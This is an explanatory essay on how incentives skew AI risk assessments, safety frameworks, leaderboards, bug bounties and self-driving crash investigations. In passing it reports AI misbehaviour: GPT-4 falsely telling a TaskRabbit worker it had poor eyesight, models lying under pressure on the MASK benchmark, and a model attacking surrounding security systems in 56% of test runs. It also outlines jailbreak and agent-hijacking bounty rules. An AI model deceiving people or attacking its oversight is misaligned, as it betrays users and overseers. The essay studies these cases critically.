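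Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation applies. This leaves more room for judgement. A company that normally likes to say it leads the field would have a reason to understate its lead, because it would have to slow down if it concluded that the lead was large and secure.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework makes a more general reservation, that its own adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

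### Why the companies rewrote their rules

OpenAI said it made its 2025 revision because it was releasing improved models more often and needed tests it could run quickly, and because it had more experience of which risks to track. Its new criteria require a tracked harm to be severe and measurable, so it dropped persuasion, which did not meet them, and left the subject to other policies. It also removed the "low" and "medium" risk levels, which it said had played no part in its decisions.

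In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to serious risks, but by August it was rewriting the document. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), most of the text dated from 2023, when many of the concerns were theoretical. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Astra's test results came before the update was finished, so the company had to work out what counted as adequate protection while a valuable model was waiting for release.

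Anthropic explains the February 2026 rewrite of its policy as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one may lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic (2026) also said the new policy was meant to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

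The employee who led the rewrite gave another reason. Under the old policy, people understood the next thresholds to require protection against government-backed thieves. He saw no plausible way to provide that in time without slowing or pausing development, possibly for years. Finding that a model had crossed one of those thresholds could therefore have badly damaged the company, and he felt enormous pressure to conclude that its models were not that capable. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions.

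This is rare first-hand evidence that a threshold can distort the assessment it depends on. The source was defending a less strict policy, but he was describing an awkward fact about his own employer, and the mechanism is plausible. People who argue honestly about an ambiguous result can still search much harder for flaws in evidence that would stop the company's work.

His remedy was to weaken the link between the finding and the penalty, so that a Risk Report could describe a high risk without automatically requiring a pause. The obvious objection is that a candid report does little good if the company then carries on. Anthropic still has to explain why it believes the benefits justify the risks, which may embarrass it or alarm its employees, but that pressure is weaker than a commitment to stop. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, would rather a company be honest about its limits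 than make promises it will not keep, but it worries that other developers will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Outsiders need to know why a company changed a rule before they can judge whether it improved the rule or avoided having to follow it. Anthropic publishes a log of its changes and explains most of them, so readers can at least dispute its reasons. The comparison of twelve frameworks found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification.

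### Claude Opus 4 and the August pause

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models had, although it had not established that the model needed them. The safeguards were required for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one of Anthropic's trials, participants planning how to acquire a biological weapon did about 2.5 times as well with Opus 4 as participants who had only the internet. Anthropic decided it could no longer rule out the danger as it had for previous models, and activated the safeguards as a precaution.

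The safeguards included stricter controls to prevent theft of the model, as well as classifiers, programs that check conversations for dangerous content and can block it. They required work from teams across the company, and classifiers also block some legitimate requests, which annoys paying customers. Nine months later, even after running a large randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, so the test result that led it to add the safeguards might have been a false alarm.

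But the company had already built most of what it needed, and it released Opus 4 with the safeguards switched on. Admitting the same uncertainty would have been much harder if it had meant a two-year halt.

Anthropic had also narrowed the security standard on May 14, eight days before the launch. The old version excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it covered. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders, as well as those compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that the main danger was many users getting an unguarded model, and that the few employees who could steal one made little difference. The argument may be correct, but when a company relaxes a standard a week before it has to meet it, it is hard to tell whether the company did so to correct the standard or for its own convenience.

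OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning in August 2026 is less clearly a response to a test result. On August 18, OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the attack on Hugging Face and preliminary evidence about Astra's hacking ability. On September 1, it wrote that the pause followed the attack and that it had used the time to secure its training systems. The attack therefore appears to have been the main cause, with the Astra result adding urgency.

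The Astra result had a clearer effect on Astra itself. OpenAI reached its preliminary finding on the evening of August 6, after a few days of evaluations, and announced it the next day along with the pause in some internal work on the model. Much of that work was still paused on August 18. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had volunteered its plans to delay the model's release. In this case, a finding against OpenAI's commercial interests went from the testers to the government very quickly.

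OpenAI also kept testing when it had an excuse to dismiss a bad result. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen some of the answers during training. OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

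When OpenAI confirmed on September 1 that Astra was over the threshold, it also judged the model's safeguards good enough for release. It had some evidence for this from a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried to attack them in 56% of cases, while Astra never did. But OpenAI designed this test too, and decided what result was good enough.

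OpenAI said the delay was expensive, but it may have had some commercial benefit. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety non-profit, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. Anthropic argued in a report that month that it did not need to pause its own work if it followed the safeguards described there. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic may have had safer models or better protection, but the companies had used different tests and set their own standards, so investors and regulators could not determine this by comparing the results.

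### When companies want a high score

AI companies want their models to do well on most tests. A high position on a public leaderboard attracts customers and brings researchers prestige, so the same choices about attempts and reporting can push scores up. This is another example of Goodhart's law.

Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, was one of the best-known leaderboards in 2025. Visitors typed a question, received answers from two anonymous models and voted for the one they preferred. LMArena turned the votes into ratings like those used in chess. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417 for one of them, Maverick, which ranked it second.

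The model with that rating was an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, different from the one people could download. Meta had mentioned this in its announcement, but LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena changed its rules and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could see what voters had liked. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

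Meta denied a separate allegation that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had recently left as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team had "fudged" the results a little by using different models for different benchmarks. He also said Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had lost confidence in the people involved. If so, the team's pursuit of a high rating eventually damaged its standing, which the rating was meant to improve.

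Shivalika Singh and colleagues examined the wider problem in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, published the same month as Llama 4. They analysed about 2 million Chatbot Arena comparisons covering 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected their own comparisons and asked the anonymous models which company had built them, which helped reveal versions that companies were testing privately. They found 27 private versions from Meta in the months before Llama 4. A provider could test many versions privately, publish the rating of the best one and never disclose the others.

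Even if all 27 versions had been equally good, the highest rating would probably have been too high. If luck typically moves a rating by 10 points in either direction, the highest of 27 will average about 20 points above the true value. Similarly, a company that reported only the lowest result from three danger tests would probably understate the danger.

Singh and colleagues also found that some companies had an advantage in access to data. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. To estimate how much such data might help, they trained a model on different amounts of it. With more of it, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test with similar questions and an automated judge, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

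LMArena disputed much of this. It said that any provider could submit private versions, that it had made this policy public in 2024, and that choosing the version users like best is an ordinary way to improve a product. It also argued that a released model keeps collecting new votes, which soon correct a lucky rating. It rejected some of the paper's figures on models with downloadable weights, and pointed out that a gain on ArenaHard is not a gain on the Arena itself.

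Collecting new votes is a good way to correct for luck, provided the company releases the same model that it tested. Meta released a different one, so new votes for the experimental version could not correct anyone's impression of the downloadable version. More votes also can't help if the developer has selected for something that voters enjoy but that makes the model worse in other ways, as OpenAI did by accident with the flattering GPT-4o.

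Companies have an incentive to score high on tests of abilities they advertise and low on tests that could block a release, so outsiders can check for bias by comparing how a company runs the two. If a developer gives its model ten attempts and the best tools on the coding tests it advertises, but one attempt and basic tools on hacking tests, it should have to explain the difference.

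## When do incentives reward exaggerated risks and exploits?

Like companies that want impressive test scores, people who report security flaws for money have a reason to exaggerate. Many software companies and projects run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, and this gives them a reason to report anything that looks like a flaw.

Suppose a project pays $1,000 for each valid report of a flaw, and an AI tool can write a plausible report for $5. If 1% of these reports are valid, a report earns $10 on average, so the sender makes an average profit of $5 per report and has an incentive to send as many as possible. The project's reviewers must read about a hundred reports to find each valid one. If each report takes an hour to review and an hour costs $100, the project spends $10,000 on review for each valid report, on top of the $1,000 reward.

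The sender profits because reports are cheap to write. If each one took a day that she valued at $200, she would need a 20% chance of success to break even. When a report costs her $5 to write, she needs only a 0.5% chance. A refundable deposit could discourage her. If she forfeited a $6 deposit for each invalid report, she would lose about 94 cents per report on average. An expert whose reports are valid half the time would lose an average of only $3 per report in deposits, although even a small fee might put off people who report flaws as a favour.

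### The end of curl's bounty

The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of phones, cars and other devices, had a similar experience. Their bounty worked well for years, and by July 2025 they had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities. But people had begun to send in unchecked, AI-written reports. Only about 5% of the reports in the first half of 2025 described a genuine vulnerability.

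Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, tried several remedies, according to LWN. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned some of them, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The project stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's notice that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives" to make up problems.

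By April the reports were much better. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that 15% to 16% of them were confirmed as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. AI tools improved over the same months, and maintainers of more than 25 other projects told him they saw the same trend, so the end of the payments may not be what improved the reports.

Some evidence suggests that money mattered too. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* describes three weeks in March when submissions more than quadrupled at Bugcrowd, a platform that runs bounties for OpenAI and other companies. Most were false or of low quality. That same month, curl, which no longer paid for reports, began to get good ones. But Bugcrowd's clients make very different products, so the comparison is only suggestive.

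Ending the payments did not reduce the number of reports. In a post excerpted by Willison (2026), Stenberg wrote that by May curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws in open-source software, paused its payments. The platform HackerOne said AI was helping people find flaws faster than projects could fix them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*.

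### Why true reports get lost

Large numbers of weak reports take up reviewers' time and also make each good report less believable, even though the evidence in it is the same. Suppose a reviewer doing a quick first read accepts 90% of the reports that describe real vulnerabilities and 20% of the others. If 15% of all reports are real, an accepted report has a 44% chance of being real. That chance falls to 19% if 5% of reports are real, and to 4% if 1% are.

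In the last case, a tired reviewer could reject everything and be right 99% of the time. An expectation of false alarms may also be why OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue after the June alert.

### How AI developers pay for jailbreaks

AI developers run their own bounties, including some for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of questions. The jailbreak must get past Anthropic's classifiers and produce detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions.

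OpenAI (2026) raised the reward in a similar programme from $25,000 to $50,000 in July. The earlier rules, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), required as proof a single prompt that made the model answer all five test questions, starting from a clean chat and without triggering moderation. Only the first person to find one would get the full reward.

Such rules make bluffing nearly pointless, because the company can run the prompt to see whether it works. Both companies also choose who can take part. Anthropic's bounty for flaws in its computer systems has a simpler rule against bluffing, which is that a report earns nothing unless it has enough detail to reproduce the problem.

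Strict proof requirements can also exclude real dangers. In March 2026 OpenAI opened a public safety bounty that covers, among other things, text that hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it leak private data. The attack has to work at least half the time, so one that works 40% of the time does not qualify, even though an attacker could try it again. The programme excludes jailbreaks.

Participants in both biology programmes must sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's participants cannot publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after it has fixed the problem, and Anthropic alone decides how much each one is worth. Secrecy makes sense for a working method of getting help with biological weapons, but it also prevents a participant who thinks the company has underrated a finding from showing it to anyone else. The companies could publish how many submissions they received, paid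 for and rejected, since these figures would not help attackers.

### Striking demonstrations

Researchers who study AI misbehaviour want attention, citations and funding. A transcript in which a model lies to its user can make the news. A team that runs 500 tests and sees nothing odd has a much less interesting result, and may not write a paper about it.

In the social sciences, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) followed 221 studies from a programme that kept records of every experiment it ran. Strong results were 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published, and 60 points more likely to be written up. Most of the unpublished null results were therefore never written up, probably because researchers expected journals to reject them. These figures may not carry over to AI, where researchers can post papers online without a journal's approval, but AI researchers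 also have limited time to write up null results.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 200 runs. A team that runs it 500 times has a 92% chance of getting at least one alarming transcript. If the team publishes only that transcript, readers cannot tell this model from one that misbehaves every time. The transcript is still worth publishing, because at that rate a model that has a million conversations a day would misbehave in about 5,000 of them, but readers also need to know that the team ran the model 500 times.

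Readers also need to know what the human testers did. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the model got a worker on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and others have retold the story. Quanta Magazine (2026) points out that OpenAI's account in the system card, a public document about a model's training and failures, left out the testers' prompts and interventions. The episode is evidence that GPT-4 could deceive someone, but much weaker evidence that it would have come up with such a plan and carried it out alone.

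### Does danger sell?

Quanta Magazine suggests that OpenAI may have gained from making its product sound scary, because the story spread as free advertising. Other critics say the same of the whole industry. In September 2026, a week after Jacob Coxon's widely read resignation from Anthropic, Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are really claiming that their own work is important and needs investment. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, also treats such warnings as advertising for the technology's power.

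David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, saying it uses fear to obtain strict rules that only it can easily follow (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’*). The investor Gavin Baker, on the same podcast as Sacks, complained that Dario Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI and making business difficult for AI companies.

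Baker's complaint does not fit well with the idea that fear is good for sales. Anthropic needs customers and data centres too, so it would profit from public fear only if it hurt competitors more. Fortune (2026) describes an Anthropic television advertisement with a burning house and rows of tombstones, which Sam Altman at first took for satire. The article suggests that viewers remembered a bleak future caused by all AI companies, including Anthropic.

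Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading developers and favour smaller ones, often by exempting companies below a certain revenue or training budget. He blamed the public's hostility on a broader loss of trust, which he thought AI companies could repair only by delivering benefits such as cures for cancer. The exemptions are a fair answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups, but a weaker one for a large competitor that falls under the same rules.

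The companies also have information that their critics lack. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that they work with models weeks before the public sees them, and have early training data on later models months ahead. A warning may therefore rest on good evidence, but people outside the company can't check that evidence and so can't tell whether the warning is exaggerated.

### Claude Mythos

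Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 gave outsiders an unusual chance to check a company's claims about its model's capabilities. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It withheld the model from the public and gave selected organisations early access through Project Glasswing so that they could fix their software first. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), by Anthropic's researchers, gives technical details of some of the vulnerabilities.

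In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, argued that a test had switched off sandboxing, a protection that real attackers would face. He also argued that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of the same work in a simplified setting, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models. The security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and criticised Anthropic for withholding details.

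Someone with access to Mythos ran it on about 178,000 lines of curl's code and sent Stenberg a report with five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. As he explains in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), his team spent several hours on them and agreed that one was a real vulnerability, which it rated as low severity. Stenberg concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing".

Stenberg also gave reasons not to generalise from this. Few programs in the world have been checked as heavily as curl, and earlier AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes, so Mythos was searching code after the easier bugs had been removed. A fair comparison would run Mythos and its competitors on the same unsearched code. He still thought that AI tools in general were far better at finding flaws than older tools that don't use AI.

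Anthropic later published results for many more projects. By May, Mythos had rated 6,202 of its findings in open-source software as high or critical severity. According to Anthropic, six independent security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of these. In November, Stenberg reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* on a third set, a list of 45 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects had sent to curl.

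| What Anthropic's tools claimed | Confirmed | Real problem, but less serious | Not a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 vulnerabilities in curl (Mythos, May) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,752 high or critical vulnerabilities in many projects (Mythos, by May) | 1,094 (62%) | 493 (28%) | 165 (9%) |
| 45 vulnerabilities in curl (scanner, November) | 5 (11%) | 36 (80%) | 4 (9%) |

About nine in ten findings in the two larger sets were real problems, and the exaggeration was mostly about their severity. Some of the 36 are explained by curl's maintainers having recently raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Human reporters also exaggerate severity. When curl began asking people to report minor flaws in public, some worried that a researcher might reveal a serious one by mistake, but Stenberg considered the risk low because it is "basically unheard of" for researchers to understate a problem.

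If the checked findings are typical, about 3,900 of the 6,202 would be high or critical severity. It would then be roughly right to cut Anthropic's figure by a third, but badly wrong to dismiss it as marketing. VulnCheck, a security company, is more doubtful. Five months into the project, it counted 202 fixed findings in Anthropic's public ledger, fewer than the number withdrawn or marked as duplicates. But a duplicate can be a real flaw that someone else reported first, and Anthropic attributes the slow progress to the time human reviewers need.

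The alarm may well have helped Anthropic's business. Its annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion by August, although Kahn attributes this partly to demand for its coding tools. A warning can be good publicity and still be accurate. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face three months after the announcement, which showed that the danger from models that can hack was real, regardless of what Mythos itself could do.

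### Safetywashing

Researchers and companies can exaggerate safety as well as danger. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, compared dozens of models' scores on benchmarks meant to measure safety with the models' general capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, and with the computing power used to train them. Many of the safety scores correlated strongly with both. A developer could therefore raise a model's safety score by making the model more capable, then present the higher score as progress on safety.

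Suppose a new model scores 75 on a safety benchmark and its predecessor scored 60. If models as capable as the new one typically score 73, perhaps only 2 of the 15 points gained came from safety work. The other 13 could still reflect a safer model, since a model that knows more medicine gives fewer dangerous answers by mistake. But the company would probably have gained them without a safety team.

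The paper is from 2024 and covers models that are long out of date. Ren and others followed it in 2025 with the MASK benchmark, which separates honesty from accuracy. They asked a model what it believed, then pressured it to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and many that did well on older tests of truthfulness lied under pressure. Benchmarks can therefore measure safety separately from capability, but a developer that wants a good score has little reason to use one that does this.

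### Telling an exaggeration from an accurate alarm

A reader who sees an alarming claim can start by checking how often similar claims have held up. In the spring of 2026, about one in six reports to curl was a confirmed vulnerability, so a reader could have expected about seven vulnerabilities in the scanner's new list of 45, which contained five. This method requires closely comparable claims. Applying curl's rate to the Mythos findings in other projects would have greatly underestimated the number of serious flaws.

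A careful report gives the number of failures as well as successes. It also includes the prompts, the tools, anything the humans did along the way, and any protections they switched off. Marcus's point about sandboxing was useful for this reason, although a test without a protection can still show what a model could do if someone found a way around that protection.

A year without harm after a warning is poor evidence that the warning was exaggerated, since people may have fixed the problem in time. Replication is better evidence, preferably by people who gain nothing from either result. Software maintainers are fairly close to neutral, because a false alarm wastes their time and a missed flaw harms their users. They can still be wrong, but Stenberg published the full Mythos report on curl in July, so anyone who thinks his team dismissed the other four findings too quickly can check them.

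## What did investigators find inside Uber's and Cruise's self-driving programmes?

Most of what outsiders know about warnings inside AI laboratories comes from the companies themselves or from anonymous employees. The record is better for self-driving cars. Uber and Cruise both put AI systems on public roads, and after each company had a serious accident, government investigators examined its data, documents and video.

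### The crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo, had an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software alternately classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

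The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking hard, so that false alarms could clear and the operator could take over. If hard braking could no longer prevent a crash, the software would not brake hard to reduce the impact. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

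The Volvo had its own automatic emergency brakes, but they switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. The brakes prevented a collision in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, which made the brakes look better, but a British research centre got broadly similar results on a test track with a moving dummy.

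The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and too little protection against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It traced all three faults to an inadequate safety culture. It found that Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing also contributed.

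### What Uber could have seen

Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department and no full-time safety manager. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, did that job as an extra duty. The same person was therefore responsible for running the tests and for judging whether they were too dangerous.

Uber could check whether operators were watching the road, because every car had a camera pointed at them. But supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a violation. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) describes a poster in Uber's garage that warned drivers about their phones.

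A few checks would probably have been enough to spot the problem. The operator spent nearly a third of her last trip looking down towards her phone. If she behaved the same way on other trips, a supervisor who checked three random moments would have had about a 70% chance of seeing her look down at least once, and checking ten would have raised that to 98%. One downward glance proves little, because operators also had to use a tablet, but several would have justified watching the whole recording.

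Instead, Uber gave her a performance award for professionalism, collaboration and initiative in the last quarter of 2017. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of her before the crash. Her managers could observe those qualities without checking whether she watched the road, so the award resembled the invented tester's bonus for standard tests.

Uber encouraged operators to report their own violations and each other's. But its policy listed phone use while driving as grounds for dismissal, which gave operators a good reason not to report themselves. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

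Uber stopped putting two people in each car in the autumn of 2017. This made reports from colleagues less likely, because the second person was best placed to notice an operator using a phone. A new tablet had made it easier to note unusual events, and Uber told the NTSB that one operator per car let it run more cars. The NTSB concluded that the change removed a safety backup and gave the remaining operator more to do.

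A clean record meant much less once operators worked alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that one operator in five regularly uses a phone, and that a colleague in the next seat would report 60% of them. An operator with no reports against her then has about a 9% chance of being a phone user. If she works alone and only 10% of phone users get reported, the chance is about 18%, close to the 20% for all operators.

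Some knowledge also failed to pass between parts of the unit. Operators often met jaywalkers, and Uber used motorised dummies to train them for it. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, yet the software could not predict that a pedestrian would cross mid-block. The engineers may well have known this and decided to rely on the operator in the meantime, which made it more important to check that she was paying attention.

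### Robbie Miller's email

Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing-operations group, emailed a warning to seven executives and lawyers, including Eric Meyhofer, the head of the self-driving unit. Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", according to The Information, which published the email in December 2018. He blamed the technology and the behaviour of the backup drivers, some of whom he considered poorly trained.

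Miller gave figures that his readers could check. He wrote that a car was damaged nearly every other day in February, according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). He also asked to have a second person in each car again, Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reports.

A Verge article (2018) gives more of the email. Miller complained that Uber had taken two weeks to properly investigate one near collision, and that nobody had followed up on a car driving onto a sidewalk until he raised it himself. He thought Uber could cut its fleet by as much as 85% without slowing the software's development, because it already had more data than it needed. His manager assured him that someone would look into his concerns, but he received no other direct reply.

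The NTSB later criticised two of the same problems, the oversight of operators and the loss of the second person. Five days was not long to respond, and a company with dozens of test cars probably receives many worried emails that are not followed by a disaster. Still, the executives could have paused the tests while they checked Miller's figures, since Uber was able to stop all its road tests the day after the crash.

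Miller left Uber the same month. If he had already decided to leave when he wrote, he had less to lose than most of his colleagues. Uber said it had included his concerns in its safety review after Herzberg's death.

### Miles, interventions and "Dara's ride"

In its findings, the NTSB did not mention bonuses, deadlines or a demonstration for the chief executive. Journalists reported that kind of pressure, relying mostly on anonymous current and former employees.

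In March 2018 the New York Times obtained internal Uber documents. According to 12 News's summary of the Times report, Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between human takeovers. Waymo, a competitor, said its cars had averaged about 5,600 miles in California. The roads were different, and the companies may have counted takeovers differently, but the gap is too large for these differences to explain fully.

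A target like this can discourage the operator from doing her job. If she drives 100 miles and takes over 10 times, she averages 10 miles per intervention. If she instead waits to see whether the car can handle three of those situations by itself, and it does, her average rises to 14.3 and she meets the target. Engineers also use interventions to find safety problems, so they would have three fewer to study.

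Dara Khosrowshahi, who became Uber's chief executive in 2017, had considered closing the self-driving unit. According to the New York Times article quoted by Boing Boing (2018), the Arizona team saw his planned visit as a critical chance to show progress. Matousek and Bort report in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term* that staff called the event "Dara's ride". Their sources said the wish to impress him was part of the reason the unit had turned off emergency braking.

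The NTSB records a technical reason for turning off Volvo's braking system. Uber and Volvo both said that their systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the car could not choose between conflicting braking commands. Uber may also have wanted to avoid sudden stops that would spoil the ride. The companies solved both technical problems within nine months of the crash, which suggests that Uber could have kept Volvo's system on earlier if it had made this a priority.

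Having a second operator in each car cost Uber money and also reduced the miles its drivers could cover. Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* says the change let Uber double the miles it got from each pair of drivers, and that one safety driver emailed Meyhofer about it. If so, someone had warned Meyhofer before Miller did.

Business Insider's *Uber employees describe a stressful and 'ridiculous' culture* reports that Ryan Kelley, a safety driver in Pittsburgh, said his team was under such pressure to log miles in December 2017 that drivers avoided bathroom breaks. After a car's violent braking made several of them ill, a manager took the car out himself, felt the problem and closed the route until engineers fixed the problem. Uber dismissed Kelley about a month later. He says it was because of his safety complaints, while Uber says he let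 a car roll through a stop sign and did not report it.

Other employees told Business Insider that questioning decisions put "a target on your back". But in a leaked staff survey from October 2018, 82% said they could report safety concerns without retaliation, 14% were neutral and 4% disagreed. The survey came after the crash and some of the reforms, so it cannot show how people felt in March. In a unit of 1,100, the 4% who disagreed would be about 44 people, who could include many of those who had tried to report something.

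### Twenty feet in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was carrying passengers in San Francisco without human drivers. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and fled, and the collision threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software did not detect that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

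Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how it had dealt with officials. According to the findings Cruise published, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met government officials on October 3. These employees included senior leaders and members of the legal and government affairs teams, some of whom gave the briefings.

Cruise planned to play the full video at each meeting and let it "speak for itself". Its staff assumed that officials would ask questions, which would give staff a chance to explain the dragging. But internet problems stopped the video from playing properly in three meetings, the engineer Dan Luu writes in his notes on the report. The employees stayed silent about what the officials probably could not see, according to OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024).

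Cruise briefed agencies including the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. NHTSA's *Consent Order* and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* show what the regulator received.

| Date in 2023 | What Cruise gave NHTSA | Did Cruise mention the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| October 3, morning | A spoken summary and a video that failed to play the dragging | No |
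| October 3, before the written report | A copy of the full video | It was visible, but nobody pointed it out |
| October 3, afternoon | The required one-day report | No |
| October 11 | The required ten-day report | No |
| November 3 | An updated report | Yes |

Even a working video was not an adequate warning. Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024) reports that two people who knew the recording said the dragging was easy to miss. An official who had just heard that another driver caused the accident would naturally focus on the first collision, and would have no reason to ask whether the car moved again unless she already knew that it had.

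The written report should have solved this problem, because NHTSA asks for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details" on its form. Cruise still omitted the dragging. Because NHTSA had explicitly asked for those details, the omission was a clear violation and not just a question of emphasis.

### Did Cruise mean to mislead?

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, among other things, and criticised a "passive, nontransparent approach" to disclosure, but it did not conclude that Cruise had intentionally misled regulators. It found that Cruise's leaders were fixated on correcting news reports that their car had caused the accident. Cruise showed journalists an incomplete video, and a spokesman wrote to colleagues, "We have no obligation to share anything with the press."

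Cruise gave NHTSA the full video on the first day, which supports the more innocent explanation, since a company trying to hide the dragging would be unlikely to do that. Its staff may have thought the video was all they had to disclose. But it is harder to explain why they also left the dragging out of the ten-day report, after a week to think about it.

In November 2024 Cruise admitted to a federal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. The admission goes further than the law firm did, although the two statements do not quite contradict each other. The charge concerned the written record, and Cruise settled without a trial, so no court tested the evidence about what individual employees intended.

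A company-commissioned inquiry has limits. Cruise was Quinn Emanuel's client and had much to gain from the result. It had already offered to settle with California's utilities regulator, and according to its filing in that case, the judge told it to attach the law firm's report to its request for approval. The Justice Department later listed the internal investigation and its publication among its reasons for leniency. Cruise had told the government about the investigation only after learning that the government had opened its own.

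These incentives affect some findings more than others. The statement that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging is easy to believe because it damaged the client, while the absence of a finding of intent helped the client and deserves more caution. But a company inquiry can get evidence that outsiders would struggle to obtain. Cruise gave prosecutors some documents that it could have withheld under attorney-client privilege.

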